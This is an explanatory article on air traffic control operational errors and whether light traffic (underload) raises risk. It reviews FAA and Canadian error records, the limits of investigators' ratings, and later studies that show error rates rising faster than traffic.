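# Air traffic control errors in light and moderate traffic, and the problem of underload

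## How controllers keep aircraft apart and how their errors are recorded

Air traffic control is the ground service that keeps aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic orderly. Controllers do this by keeping every pair of aircraft at least a prescribed distance apart. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer than that distance both horizontally and vertically. In the United States, most of these errors have occurred in light or average traffic, even though controllers have more aircraft to handle in the busiest hours. Some researchers have concluded that too little work is itself a hazard. They call this underload, a level of demand so low that attention or performance suffers.

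### What a radar controller does

Towers handle aircraft on runways and taxiways and during take-off and landing. Radar approach facilities handle aircraft beyond that, out to about 40 miles from the airport, and en route centres guide aircraft at high altitude, generally above 17,000 feet, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), an audit of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Each centre divides its airspace into sectors, and one controller or a small team is responsible for each sector.

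When an airliner nears the boundary of a sector, its current controller offers it to the controller of the next sector, who accepts it. This is called a handoff. The pilot then checks in on the new radio frequency. The radar display shows the aircraft as a symbol with its call sign, altitude and speed beside it. From these the controller has to work out where the aircraft will be in several minutes and whether any other aircraft will be there too. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so a pair 80 miles apart will be within five miles of each other in less than five minutes. The controller therefore has to act before the symbols look close. Projecting flight paths in this way is highly demanding, according to the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a US review of human factors in air traffic control.

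If two paths conflict, the controller issues a clearance, which tells a pilot what altitude, heading, speed or route to fly. The pilot repeats it, and the controller checks this readback for mistakes, since a pilot who has misheard an altitude will fly to the wrong one. When the aircraft reaches the far boundary of the sector, the controller hands it to the next controller. Between these steps, the controller calls neighbouring sectors and makes keyboard entries. At the time of the early error studies, controllers also updated paper strips that carried each flight's details. The steps are the same in light traffic. A controller with four aircraft still has to project four paths and check every readback, but has longer gaps between tasks.

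Controllers in en route airspace must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so one aircraft may cross directly over another if 1,000 feet lie between them. When the FAA gathered its early data, the vertical minimum was 2,000 feet between 29,000 and 45,000 feet, as Rodgers (1993) explains in *An Examination of the Operational Error Database for Air Route Traffic Control*, a pair of studies from the agency's medical institute. By 1990 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation, had produced guidance for halving that figure, according to *Operational Research and Development* (1990). But the 2,000-foot rule still governed more than a quarter of the US errors from 2001 to 2003 that Bailey, Schroeder and Pounds (2005) analysed in *The Air Traffic Control Operational Errors Severity Index*. Two jets four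 miles apart at 31,000 and 32,000 feet therefore counted as an error in the older files but would be legal under a 1,000-foot rule.

Most losses of separation do not come close to a collision. Of the 1,053 en route errors from 1988 to 1991 in the second study, 15 were in the FAA's "major" class, which means the aircraft were less than half a mile apart horizontally and less than 500 feet apart vertically.

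### How a loss of separation becomes a record

The FAA has had a formal error-reporting programme since the 1960s. For about two decades it relied largely on controllers and their supervisors to report errors. In 1983 the NTSB, the board that investigates US transport accidents, concluded that FAA headquarters had an inaccurate picture of error reporting in its facilities.

The en route centres began detecting errors automatically in 1984, using a computer that raises an alarm whenever two radar-tracked aircraft come closer than the separation minimum. The conflict alert on the controller's own display is a different tool, which predicts a loss of separation about two minutes ahead so that the controller can prevent it. Automatic detection made errors much harder to hide, but the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported three incidents at the Palmdale centre in California in which controllers had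 allegedly tried to conceal a loss of separation. One of the controllers resigned and the FAA disciplined the other two.

Under the FAA's *Operational Error Detection Program (OEDP)* (2002), staff at the centre had to log each alarm and decide whether it was valid. Many alarms have innocent explanations. For example, the computer may have swapped the labels of two radar targets, or the military may have taken responsibility for separating its own aircraft. If the alarm was valid, investigators had to decide who was at fault for the loss of separation. The FAA called the loss an operational error if the controller's actions had caused it and a pilot deviation if the pilot's had.

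For an operational error, a quality assurance specialist at the facility filled in a final report. Two entries in the report are relevant to underload.

The first is the number of aircraft the controller was working, meaning aircraft they had identified on radar or had in radio contact. Rodgers could not establish whether investigators consistently counted the aircraft at the moment of the loss or over some period around it.

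The second is the complexity rating, a score from 1 ("easy") to 5 ("complex") for the overall difficulty of the controller's task. The specialist was to weigh the weather, the mix of traffic, the variety of operations, the altitudes and airspace available, and the amount of coordination with other controllers. Ratings tended to rise with the number of aircraft. In the files for 1985 to 1988, the correlation between the two was 0.61, and errors with an "easy" rating involved 4 aircraft on average, compared with 14 for errors with a "complex" rating. But traffic varied widely within each rating. "Easy" situations had from 1 to 13 aircraft, "complex" ones had from 5 to 40, and one specialist rated a situation with 25 aircraft "average". Some of this variation must reflect real differences in difficulty, since five aircraft climbing and descending around a thunderstorm can be harder work than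 a dozen in level flight on parallel routes. Some of it is probably inconsistency between specialists. Even the report form and its instruction guide labeled the two ends of the scale differently. The specialist also knew when choosing the rating that the controller had just made an error, and there are no comparable ratings for hours without errors.

The files also have gaps, because the FAA did not require a final report for every error it classed as minor. Some minor errors are therefore missing from the comparison of errors with workload. The 1985 to 1988 files also include operational deviations, in which an aircraft enters another controller's airspace without approval but stays properly separated. The entries on causes are often too vague to be useful. "Inappropriate use of displayed data" accounted for half of the reports in a later FAA database, and the DOT Office of Inspector General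 pointed out that this phrase does not show whether a controller was tired or badly trained.

En route records are still more reliable. Nearly 300 approach facilities and towers relied for years on controllers to report their own errors, and managers at the Dallas/Fort Worth approach facility deliberately misclassified errors as pilot deviations or "non-events". Counts can also jump for reasons that have little to do with controllers' performance. Reported operational errors across the US rose by 53 percent between fiscal years 2009 and 2010, from 1,234 to 1,887. Nearly a quarter of that rise came from 147 landings in Southern California that counted as errors because the FAA had withdrawn a local waiver on spacing. Yet errors also rose by 39 percent at the en route centres, where the detector had run for many years, so the auditors concluded that part of the rise was real.

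### What replaced "operational error"

The FAA dropped the term from its reporting rules on 30 January 2012, when *Air Traffic Organization Occurrence Reporting* (2012) took effect. The new order cancelled the old quality assurance order and defined "loss of standard separation". Employees now had to file a mandatory occurrence report for any suspected loss, and an alarm from the detector became an electronic occurrence report. A loss in which the aircraft kept less than 66 percent of the required distance became a "risk analysis event". The stated aim was to learn why events happen rather than who was at fault.

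The agency had already been moving this way. In 2007 it created a "proximity event" for losses in which the aircraft kept at least 90 percent of the minimum, and these no longer counted as operational errors. From July 2009, under an amendment to the FAA's *Air Traffic Quality Assurance* (2002), reports stopped identifying the controller. The 2012 change also moved investigations from the individual facilities to three regional offices, though the auditors were still writing "operational error" in 2013. According to the current text of the FAA's *Air Traffic Organization (ATO) Occurrence Reporting* (2022), in October 2020 the FAA removed electronic occurrence reports and the old detection programme from its rules and brought in an automated system that picks out risky operations for review. Counts from before and after 2012 therefore measure somewhat different things, and the term "operational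 error" belongs to the older counts.

### Taskload and workload

Rodgers treats both the aircraft count and the complexity rating as measures of workload. Strictly, the aircraft count measures taskload, the external demand on the controller. Workload is the effort the controller makes to meet that demand, and it depends on skill, the available tools and how the controller chooses to work. The complexity rating doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is an outsider's estimate of how hard the task was.

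Taskload and workload can differ because controllers adapt. When traffic rises, they spend less time on each aircraft, a pattern that the French researcher Jean-Claude Sperandio described in 1971. They may also drop less important tasks, ask a colleague to take one over, or put aircraft into holding patterns. Workload then rises more slowly than traffic, though holding aircraft also changes the taskload itself. In light traffic, workload may be higher than the taskload suggests. The National Research Council argued that staying alert for rare events takes considerable effort even when there is little to do.

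Researchers usually explain errors in light traffic by one of two failures of attention. One is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer events, or take longer to detect them, the longer they monitor. In laboratory tasks, most of the decrement appears within half an hour. It results from time spent watching for something that seldom happens, and it can occur without automation.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. It does not necessarily increase with time on watch, and a busy person can be complacent as easily as an idle one. Someone who seldom checks a system that almost never fails may be dividing their attention sensibly, so showing that a person was complacent requires showing how often they should have checked.

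### The underload claim, strong and weak

People who say that light traffic is dangerous may be making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that an hour of light traffic carries more risk than an hour of moderate traffic. If that is true, a supervisor could make a sector safer by giving its controller more to do. The weak claim is that risk falls with traffic, but by a smaller proportion, so a sector with half the aircraft would have more than half the hourly risk. This would mean that quiet periods are less safe than they look, but it would not be a reason to add traffic.

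In symbols, let $r_L$ and $r_M$ be the errors per hour in light and moderate traffic, and $n_L$ and $n_M$ the average number of aircraft in each. The strong claim is $r_L > r_M$. The weak claim is $r_L / r_M > n_L / n_M$. Anything that satisfies the strong claim satisfies the weak one too. (Counting aircraft is a choice. Four aircraft make 6 pairs and eight make 28, so anyone who measures the opportunity for conflict in pairs would expect risk to fall faster than traffic to begin with.)

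Neither claim follows from the share of errors that occur in light traffic, which is the fact that started the discussion. *The Loss of Prescribed Separation between Aircraft* (Schroeder, 1982) had already noted that the share under light workloads had been growing since 1965, and in the 1985 to 1988 files close to two-thirds of errors occurred at average or lower complexity. But the share of errors in light traffic depends on the hourly risk multiplied by the number of hours, and the error files don't record these two quantities separately.

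An invented example makes this plain. Suppose a centre records 100 errors in 100,000 hours of sector work, 50 of them in light traffic averaging four aircraft and 50 in moderate traffic averaging eight. The share of errors in light traffic is one half, whatever else is true. What it means depends entirely on how the hours divide:

| Hours in light traffic | Errors per 1,000 light hours | Errors per 1,000 moderate hours | Claim that holds |
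|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 0.83 | Strong and weak |
| 60% | 0.83 | 1.25 | Weak only |
| 75% | 0.67 | 2.00 | Neither |

In the last row, an hour of moderate traffic is three times as risky as an hour of light traffic, but half of all errors still happen in light traffic.

Rodgers acknowledges that the files could not identify the cause of the pattern without the percentage of time that controllers spent at each level of traffic. Investigators wrote a report when separation failed, so a quiet shift that ended without incident did not appear in the error file. Even a complete log of hours would not establish the cause, because light traffic tends to come at particular times. In Canada, Paul Stager and colleagues found that many of the errors at low taskload occurred late at night and early in the morning, when people are sleepy whether or not they have enough to do.

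## US and Canadian error records from 1965 to 1991

The link between errors and light traffic dates back to the FAA's first formal error reports. A. M. Kershner compared the errors of 1965 and 1966 with the controllers' age, workload and time on shift. In 1977 G. C. Kinney, J. Spahn and R. A. Amato published a study of controllers' performance for MITRE, a research company that works for the FAA. *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues, 2006), an FAA survey of 45 years of research, reports Spahn's finding that more of the errors from 1974 to 1976 occurred in light and moderate traffic than in heavy traffic.

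The FAA researcher David Schroeder then combined figures from several earlier studies into a series covering 1965 to 1980, with gaps. In *The Loss of Prescribed Separation between Aircraft*, he reported that 40 to 50 percent of errors occurred under moderate workload, more than under light or heavy workload. Since 1965, the share under heavy workload had fallen and the share under light workload had risen.

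This trend is weaker evidence than it looks because investigators decided for themselves whether traffic had been light, moderate or heavy. Schroeder and colleagues found little assurance that investigators had used the same criteria, even within one facility. Traffic was also growing, so an investigator in 1980 may have called a load "moderate" that one in 1965 would have called "heavy". That shift alone could have produced the trend, without any change in how controllers made errors.

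Canadian records gave a similar result. In 1990 Paul Stager and D. Hameluck analysed the investigation reports on 301 "operating irregularities" and found that they were more frequent under low or moderate workload and normal complexity. They found no direct relationship between the irregularities and rated workload. The National Research Council later cited their work when it argued that underload can be as harmful as overload.

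### Errors by complexity and number of aircraft

Schroeder and Lendell Nye carried out a more detailed analysis, the first of the two studies in Rodgers. They took the final reports on 2,048 errors and deviations at US en route centres from 1985 to 1988 and sorted them by complexity rating. The second study, by Mark Rodgers and Nye, covers 1,053 errors from 1988 to 1991, and the ratings have much the same spread:

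| Complexity rating | Errors, 1985–88 | Share, 1985–88 | Average aircraft, 1985–88 | Share, 1988–91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 155 | 8% | 4.0 | 10% |
| 2 (below average) | 356 | 17% | 6.0 | 19% |
| 3 (average) | 800 | 39% | 8.7 | 36% |
| 4 (above average) | 576 | 28% | 11.4 | 29% |
| 5 (complex) | 161 | 8% | 14.3 | 7% |

In the earlier files, 25 percent of errors had one of the two lowest ratings and 36 percent had one of the two highest. Schroeder and Nye also sorted the errors by the number of aircraft the controller was working. They found that 31 percent occurred with 1 to 6 aircraft, 45 percent with 7 to 11, and 24 percent with 12 or more.

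Errors continued to shift toward quieter conditions during these years. When an error occurred, controllers were handling an average of 9.6 aircraft in 1985 and 8.7 in 1988, although the centres' yearly traffic grew from 32.3 million to 35.9 million operations. The share of errors with an "easy" rating rose from 5 to 11 percent.

These figures are easy to misread because the middle categories are so large that adding one to either the lower or the higher end produces a majority of errors. Sixty-four percent of errors occurred at average or lower complexity, but 75 percent occurred at average or higher complexity. Similarly, 76 percent of errors involved 11 aircraft or fewer, and 69 percent involved seven or more.

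This may help to explain an apparent contradiction in the older research. When Spahn looked at the complexity of the traffic rather than the amount, a higher percentage of errors occurred in moderate and heavy complexity. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that amount and complexity together may affect errors more than amount alone. That is possible, but both of Spahn's results include errors in moderate conditions, so they could describe much the same spread of errors.

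The matter is still unsettled if the middle category is left out, because the two measures give opposite results. Errors were more common in conditions rated hard than in those rated easy (36 against 25 percent), but also more common with few aircraft than with many (31 against 24 percent). The second result also depends on Schroeder and Nye's cutoff for "few", which they could have set at five aircraft instead of six.

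The records show that errors are not confined to heavy traffic, but they give less support to the idea that errors occur when a controller has almost nothing to do. Only 8 percent of the errors from 1985 to 1988 had an "easy" rating. In a later MITRE analysis of errors from 1999 to 2003, which Schroeder and colleagues describe, only 1 percent of en route errors occurred when the controller was working just two aircraft.

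### Why the centres' figures differ

The national averages hide large differences between centres. In Denver, 53 percent of errors had an above-average complexity rating, compared with 21 percent in Miami. The two measures of traffic can also give very different impressions of the same centre:

| Centre | Errors | 1–6 aircraft | 12 or more aircraft | Below-average complexity | Above-average complexity |
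|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 135 | 45% | 11% | 19% | 28% |
| Denver | 78 | 15% | 40% | 18% | 53% |
| Los Angeles | 126 | 53% | 7% | 29% | 46% |
| San Juan | 33 | 15% | 48% | 36% | 42% |
| All centres | 2,039 | 31% | 24% | 25% | 36% |

More than half of the errors at Los Angeles occurred in light traffic, with six aircraft or fewer, and only 7 percent involved 12 or more. Yet investigators rated 46 percent of its errors as above average in complexity, so many of the controllers with few aircraft must have had a hard task in the investigators' judgement. San Juan had the highest share of errors rated below average in complexity, although nearly half of its errors involved 12 aircraft or more.

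Schroeder and Nye could not tell whether such differences came from the airspace or from the raters. In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task*, Endsley and Rodgers (1997) were more critical of the ratings, pointing out that the FAA had not clearly defined the scale and that investigators typically received little or no training in what to consider.

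Raters may have judged complexity against what was normal at their own centre. Centres with more traffic tended to report that their errors happened in less complex conditions (a correlation of −0.34). This could be because busy centres have a larger share of their errors in easy conditions, or because people who see heavy traffic every day are less likely to call it complex, but the files don't show which explanation is correct.

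The missing reports on minor errors add further uncertainty, and Schroeder and Nye also left out any report with incomplete workload information. The true share of errors in light traffic is higher than 25 or 31 percent if facilities were more likely to skip the report after a minor error in a quiet sector, and lower if they were more likely to skip it when they were busy.

When whole centres or sectors are compared, those with more demanding work tend to have more errors. Schroeder and Nye tried to predict the number of errors at each centre from its total traffic, the proportion of its controllers who were fully qualified, and the average complexity rating of its errors. Together these accounted for about 84 percent of the variation between centres, and total traffic was by far the strongest predictor. Centres had fewer errors when a higher proportion of their controllers were fully qualified,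 and more when the average complexity rating was higher. According to Schroeder and colleagues, a 1989 study by Grossberg found a correlation of 0.44 between a sector's complexity and its number of errors at the Chicago centre.

Neither result shows that a controller becomes more error-prone as traffic increases. A busier centre has more controllers working more hours, so it would have more errors even if the risk per hour were the same. A complex sector may be difficult even in light traffic.

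### How the mistakes change with traffic

If controllers make errors in light traffic for different reasons than in heavy traffic, then we should expect to see different causes in the reports. Schroeder and Nye tested this by comparing the number of aircraft in each error with the average for errors at the same centre. That way, eight aircraft could count as light at one centre and heavy at another. They grouped the errors by standard deviation, a measure of spread that was 4.5 aircraft for all centres combined, and calculated how often investigators had cited each type of cause:

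| Aircraft compared with the centre's average | Errors | Coordination | Radar display | Communication | Data posting | Relief briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 standard deviation below | 290 | 42% | 49% | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| Within 1 standard deviation | 1,438 | 27% | 58% | 30% | 19% | 4% |
| 1 to 2 standard deviations above | 231 | 25% | 57% | 29% | 30% | 6% |
| 2 or more standard deviations above | 89 | 37% | 56% | 29% | 37% | 10% |

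(The percentages in a row add up to more than 100 because an error could have several causes.)

"Data posting" errors, which are mistakes in computer entries or on paper flight strips, became much more common as traffic rose, as we would expect if busy controllers fall behind on their records. Problems with relief briefings, in which one controller hands the position over to another, also became more common, though they were rare throughout.

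Coordination failures, meaning failures to pass required information to another controller, sector or facility, followed a different pattern. Investigators cited them in 42 percent of the errors with the fewest aircraft and 37 percent of those with the most, but in about a quarter of the errors in between. Their ordinary correlation with the number of aircraft was close to zero (−0.04), because a correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data, and the high figures at the two ends cancel out.

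Some of the 42 percent figure for light traffic probably reflects operational deviations rather than losses of separation. The files for these years include both, and an unapproved entry into another controller's airspace is almost by definition a failure of coordination. Such a deviation needs only one aircraft, so it can happen in a nearly empty sector. The high figure therefore doesn't necessarily show that controllers with little to do forget to call neighbouring controllers.

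Investigators cited the radar display slightly less often in errors with the fewest aircraft (49 percent) than in those with close to the average number (58 percent). These figures do not fit well with the theory that controllers stop watching the screen when traffic is light. The FAA's form defined "inappropriate use of displayed data" to include a failure to keep constant watch on the display, so if inattention to the screen were the main cause of errors in light traffic, investigators should have cited the display more often there.

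This is only modest evidence against the theory. Investigators tended not to cite the radar display when they had already blamed coordination, so citations of the display fell partly because citations of coordination rose. Investigators also had to infer after the fact what a controller had been attending to. All of these relationships are weak. The strongest is a correlation of 0.16 between the number of aircraft and whether investigators cited data posting, which means that the number of aircraft accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in those citations.

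### Whether errors in light traffic are less serious

Errors in light traffic might matter less if they were mostly small infringements. Rodgers and Nye expected more severe errors to occur under heavy workload, and they tested this with the FAA's severity scale. The scale gave up to 10 points for lost vertical separation and up to 10 for lost horizontal separation. An error scoring 20 was "major", 14 to 19 was "moderate" and 13 or less was "minor". For example, two aircraft at 20,000 feet that passed a little over two miles apart horizontally and 550 feet apart vertically would score 5 points for horizontal separation and 9 for vertical, a total of 14, which is a moderate error. Another half mile of horizontal separation would have made it minor.

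Severity was almost unrelated to traffic. Controllers were working an average of 8.35 aircraft in minor errors and 8.50 in moderate ones, with average complexity ratings of 3.02 and 3.09. Among errors with an "easy" rating, 27 percent were moderate, compared with 31 percent of those with a "complex" rating, a difference well within what chance would produce. Above 29,000 feet, moderate errors did involve more aircraft than minor ones (10.6 against 8.8), but there were only 34 of them.

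The 15 major errors fit the same pattern. Controllers were working an average of 8.47 aircraft, with a range from 2 to 15. Six of the errors had an above-average rating, four were average, two were below average and three were "easy". The proportion of "easy" ratings is twice that in the file as a whole, but three or more would occur about one time in six even if major errors had the same mix of ratings as all the others. The difference therefore doesn't show that light traffic produces the worst errors.

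Aircraft came about as close together in the light-traffic errors as in those in busy sectors, so the light-traffic errors are hard to dismiss as technicalities. The study compared errors only with other errors, so it does not show how often they happen in light traffic.

When all the aircraft involved were in level flight, 43 percent of the errors were moderate, compared with 22 percent when all were climbing. Rodgers and Nye suggested that controllers may pay less attention to aircraft in level flight, but the scoring may explain some of the difference. Below 29,000 feet, two level aircraft that lose separation are normally at the same altitude, so the error gets the full 10 points for vertical separation. An aircraft climbing through another's altitude may still be several hundred feet above or below it when the two are closest.

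### Whether the controller saw the error coming

Investigators also recorded whether the controller knew an error was developing. Rodgers and Nye found that the controller had known in 267 of the 1,053 errors, or about a quarter. Only 21 percent of these were of moderate severity, while the share for the rest works out to about 33 percent. Horizontal separation was also 0.28 miles greater on average when the controller had known. A controller who sees a conflict late can still turn one of the aircraft and keep the loss of separation small.

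The causes of the more severe errors fit this explanation. In 206 errors, the controller missed a pilot's incorrect readback of a clearance. Of these, 41 percent were moderate, compared with 22 percent of the errors caused by misuse of the radar display (excluding the conflict alert). After missing an incorrect readback, the controller believes the conflict is solved and has no particular reason to check that pair of aircraft again.

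But did controllers lose awareness because they had too little to do? Rodgers and Nye offered four possible explanations:

- Awareness falls as workload rises, because the controller has too much to keep track of.
- Awareness falls when workload drops after a busy period.
- Awareness falls when workload stays very low for a long time.
- Awareness falls after a long period of high workload, because the controller is tired.

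Only the third explanation is underload in the usual sense, though in the second the danger also arises in a quiet period. Rodgers and Nye could not choose between the explanations because they knew how much traffic there was at the time of the error, but not during the previous hour.

Their figures for individual centres allow a rough test of whether controllers were less aware of developing errors when workload was low. They divided 20 centres into two groups, one with relatively low workload at the time of moderate errors and one with relatively high workload. Awareness varied among the low-workload centres. Controllers in Chicago had been aware of none of their 31 moderate errors as they developed, but those in New York had been aware of 31 percent and those in Oakland 36 percent. If we pool the centres in each group, controllers had been aware of about 22 of 128 errors (17 percent) at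 the low-workload centres and 32 of 174 (18 percent) at the high-workload centres. These are averages for whole centres and could hide a relationship between workload and awareness in individual errors, but they give no sign that controllers with less traffic were less aware.

Data on individual errors lead to the same conclusion. In *En Route Operational Errors and Situation Awareness*, Durso, Truitt and colleagues (1998) compared aware and unaware controllers in the en route errors of 1993. Neither the traffic situation nor the controllers' characteristics distinguished the two groups. Unaware controllers had more severe errors, as in the earlier files, and were more likely to make certain technical and cognitive mistakes. When the researchers controlled for how often each group made these mistakes, the difference in severity disappeared. Awareness by itself may therefore not protect against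 severe errors, and unaware controllers may have had closer encounters because of the kinds of mistakes they made.

The experiment by Endsley and Rodgers gives the clearest evidence that heavy traffic reduces awareness. They replayed the radar picture and radio recordings from 14 errors at the Atlanta centre to 20 controllers who worked there. Each controller watched the ten minutes before an error. The replay stopped and the screen went blank two minutes before the loss of separation and again when it happened. Each time, the controllers had to mark every aircraft they could remember on a map of the sector, give details such as its altitude, speed and heading, and say which pairs had lost separation or were about to.

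Both the number of aircraft and the workload controllers said they felt were related to how well they could report this information. Under high workload, they seemed to pay less attention to some aircraft so that they could keep track of the more important ones. They also reported higher workload at the moment of the error than at the earlier stop.

It is hard to tell from these results what causes errors. Remembering 15 aircraft is harder than remembering five, whether or not the controller would have missed a conflict among them. The higher workload at the second stop could have come from watching a conflict unfold. Endsley and Rodgers also acknowledged that the controllers' awareness might differ from that of a controller at work, because they were only watching, with no clearances to give and no responsibility for the outcome. Every replay ended in an error, so the experiment could not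 compare how often errors occur at different workloads. The National Research Council nevertheless treated an earlier version of this research as apparent evidence that high workload goes with more errors.

Debra Jones and Mica Endsley had tried a more direct approach in 1996, using incidents that pilots and controllers had reported voluntarily to NASA. In 33 of these incidents the problem involved a controller, and the most common fault was a failure to monitor or observe available information. According to a summary by Endsley and Rodgers, distraction by another task accounted for 53 percent of these failures, high workload for 18 percent and poor vigilance for 12 percent. The numbers are small, and the reports came from volunteers, who may find it easier to recall an interruption than a lapse of attention.

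## Whether an hour of light traffic is riskier than an hour of heavy traffic

The older error files could not show how risky an hour of light traffic was, because they left out the hours without errors. In the 2000s, researchers began to add this missing data from the centres' computer counts of aircraft, daily flight totals and recordings of ordinary operations. In most of their results, an hour of heavy traffic is much riskier than an hour of light traffic, even though heavy traffic accounts for a minority of errors.

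### How the riskiest hours can produce a minority of errors

The base-rate objection to the underload claim is that quiet hours may produce most of the errors simply because there are so many of them. A second invented example shows how strong this effect can be when risk rises steeply with traffic. Suppose a sector has 5 aircraft for 60 percent of the time, 9 for 30 percent and 14 for 10 percent, and that errors per hour rise with the square of the number of aircraft:

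| Aircraft | Share of hours | Relative risk per hour | Hours × risk | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 25 | 15.0 | 25% |
| 9 | 30% | 81 | 24.3 | 41% |
| 14 | 10% | 196 | 19.6 | 33% |

An hour with 14 aircraft is nearly eight times as risky as an hour with 5. Someone who had only the error reports might instead conclude that heavy traffic keeps controllers alert, because two-thirds of the errors happened with nine aircraft or fewer.

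A third of the errors in this sector occur in the busiest tenth of the hours. If every hour were equally risky, the errors would split 60, 30 and 10 percent, as the hours do.

### Why conflicts should grow faster than traffic

The example uses a square because a loss of separation needs two aircraft, and $n$ aircraft form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Doubling the traffic from five aircraft to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45, a factor of 4.5. With more aircraft, the factor gets closer to the four that a square law gives. With very few it is higher; for example, going from two aircraft to four raises the number of pairs from one to six.

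Most pairs never come near each other. Suppose that any given pair has a small chance $p$ per hour of being on conflicting paths, and that the controller fails to resolve a fraction $m$ of the conflicts. The expected number of errors per hour is then

$$r(n) = p \, m \, \frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

Errors therefore rise roughly with the square of traffic even if $m$ is constant, meaning the controller is equally reliable at all times. A steeper rise suggests that controllers miss a larger fraction of conflicts when they are busy. A shallower rise suggests that they miss a larger fraction when traffic is light. That would be a kind of underload, but the light hours would still be safer.

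This model is simplified. Airspace designers put opposing flows at different altitudes, and aircraft following each other along a route at the same speed stay apart without help, so $p$ varies widely between pairs. $p$ may also change as a sector fills up.

Researchers usually fit a simpler curve, $r(n) = c\,n^q$, where the exponent $q$ shows how steeply errors rise with traffic. Doubling the traffic multiplies errors by $2^q$, so errors double if $q$ is 1 and quadruple if $q$ is 2. The strong version of the underload claim, that a light hour is riskier than a moderate one, requires $q$ to be below 0, while the weak version, that risk falls by a smaller proportion than traffic, requires $q$ to be below 1.

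### Errors per hour for each number of aircraft

Dan Murphy of the FAA and Gerald Shapiro of the CNA Corporation, a research organisation, tested this with en route errors from fiscal years 2002 to 2005. They presented the work at a US–European research seminar in July 2007. Murphy (2007) told a later workshop, in *NextGen and Safety*, that some people doubted errors were linked to the number of aircraft and favoured a "light traffic" or "post-peak" hypothesis. He answered that the number of errors has to be compared with the number of opportunities for error. He could use data from the centres' main computers to work out how many aircraft were in each sector at any moment, and so how much time sectors spent with each number of aircraft.

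Errors were most common with 8 to 10 aircraft in the sector, but sectors most often had 4 aircraft and rarely had more than 10. If every hour were equally risky, errors would have been most common with 4 aircraft.

Murphy divided the errors by the hours and found that the rate rose steeply with traffic. A power curve with an exponent of 2.43 fitted the points closely ($R^2$ = 0.99). On that curve, a sector with 4 aircraft has about 76 errors per million hours, or one every 13,000 hours. A sector with 9 aircraft has about 545, or one every 1,800 hours.

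These rates depend on counting aircraft the same way for errors and for ordinary hours. Murphy computed the hours from instantaneous counts. If the error counts came from investigators' reports, some may cover a longer period around the error, as Rodgers suspected of the older files, and so be too high. This would make the curve too steep, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result. Even if investigators had counted two aircraft too many every time, errors would have peaked at 6 to 8 aircraft, still well above the usual 4.

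The curve also combines sectors from all over the country. The sectors that often have 14 aircraft differ from those that usually have 4, and they may be harder to work at any traffic level. Some of the steepness could therefore reflect differences between sectors rather than rising traffic within a sector. Murphy and Shapiro fitted separate curves for some of the centres, which removes part of this problem, but each centre still has dozens of sectors.

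Whole centres show a similar pattern. Murphy found that serious errors per aircraft handled rose as about the 1.5 power of a centre's annual traffic, so the total number of errors rose as about the 2.5 power. This shows more than the higher error counts at busy centres in the 1980s, because errors per aircraft would have stayed flat if extra traffic had simply meant more sectors with the same load in each.

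### What daily traffic adds

Other researchers have compared the number of errors each day with that day's traffic. According to Seelhorst and Hansen, *The Safety of Efficiency* (Hansen and Zhang, 2004) found that daily errors across all US approach facilities rose in proportion to daily traffic raised to the power of about 1.7.

Seelhorst and Hansen (2013), in *Impacts of Reporting Rules and Facility Consolidation on Recorded Operational Errors*, looked at individual facilities, using data from the 16 largest approach facilities from October 2004 to June 2009. The data included 1,798 errors over 27,710 facility-days, or about 0.065 errors per facility per day.

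They used a Poisson model, a standard choice for counts of rare events. If $\lambda$ is the number of errors expected at a facility on a given day, the probability of exactly $y$ errors is

$$P(Y = y) = \frac{e^{-\lambda} \lambda^{y}}{y!}.$$

With $\lambda$ at its average of 0.065, a facility has a 94 percent chance of no errors that day and a 6 percent chance of one. The model then lets $\lambda$ depend on the conditions:

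$$\ln \lambda = \alpha + \beta \ln(\text{traffic}) + \text{terms for weather, season and reporting rules}.$$

Because traffic enters as a logarithm, $\lambda$ is proportional to traffic raised to the power $\beta$, so $\beta$ is the exponent.

The first version of the model gave an exponent of only 1.31 for all errors and 1.48 for the most serious ones. Seelhorst and Hansen suspected that large consolidated facilities were distorting the result. Four of the 16 facilities (Southern California, Northern California, New York and Potomac, which serves the Washington area) each handle several major airports and work more like a group of smaller facilities in one building.

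Suppose that errors rise with the square of traffic, and that two identical facilities each have 1,000 flights and one error over some period. If one of them grew to 2,000 flights, it would have four errors. If the two instead moved into the same building, the combined facility would also have 2,000 flights, but only two errors. An analyst who treated the merged facility as an ordinary one would conclude that errors rise only in proportion to traffic.

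When Seelhorst and Hansen allowed the consolidated facilities to have a different base level of errors, the exponent rose to 2.04 for all errors and 1.95 for the most serious. The consolidated facilities had about 62 percent fewer errors than an ordinary facility would with the same traffic. A square law would produce a reduction of this size if each consolidated facility were made up of two or three equal parts, so the explanation fits both the size and direction of the effect.

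In a longer version of the study, Seelhorst and Hansen, in *Temporal Analysis of Operational Errors at Air Traffic Control Facilities*, applied the same method to en route centres and found an exponent of 2.53. The results can be compared by asking what would happen if traffic doubled:

| Study | Facilities | Measure of traffic | Exponent | Errors if traffic doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy | En route sectors | Aircraft in the sector | 2.43 | 5.4 times as many per hour |
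| Hansen and Zhang | All approach facilities | Daily total | about 1.7 | 3.2 times as many |
| Seelhorst and Hansen, first model | 16 approach facilities | Daily total | 1.31 | 2.5 times as many |
| Seelhorst and Hansen, consolidated facilities separated | 16 approach facilities | Daily total | 2.04 | 4.1 times as many |
| Seelhorst and Hansen | En route centres | Daily total | 2.53 | 5.8 times as many |

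Every exponent is above 1, so none of these studies supports even the weak underload claim over the range of traffic it covers.

The daily studies are weaker evidence than Murphy's, because a daily total does not show how many aircraft a controller was handling at the time of the error. If errors happen mainly in the lull after a rush, a bigger rush might lead to more errors in the lull, and they would appear in the model as an effect of heavy traffic.

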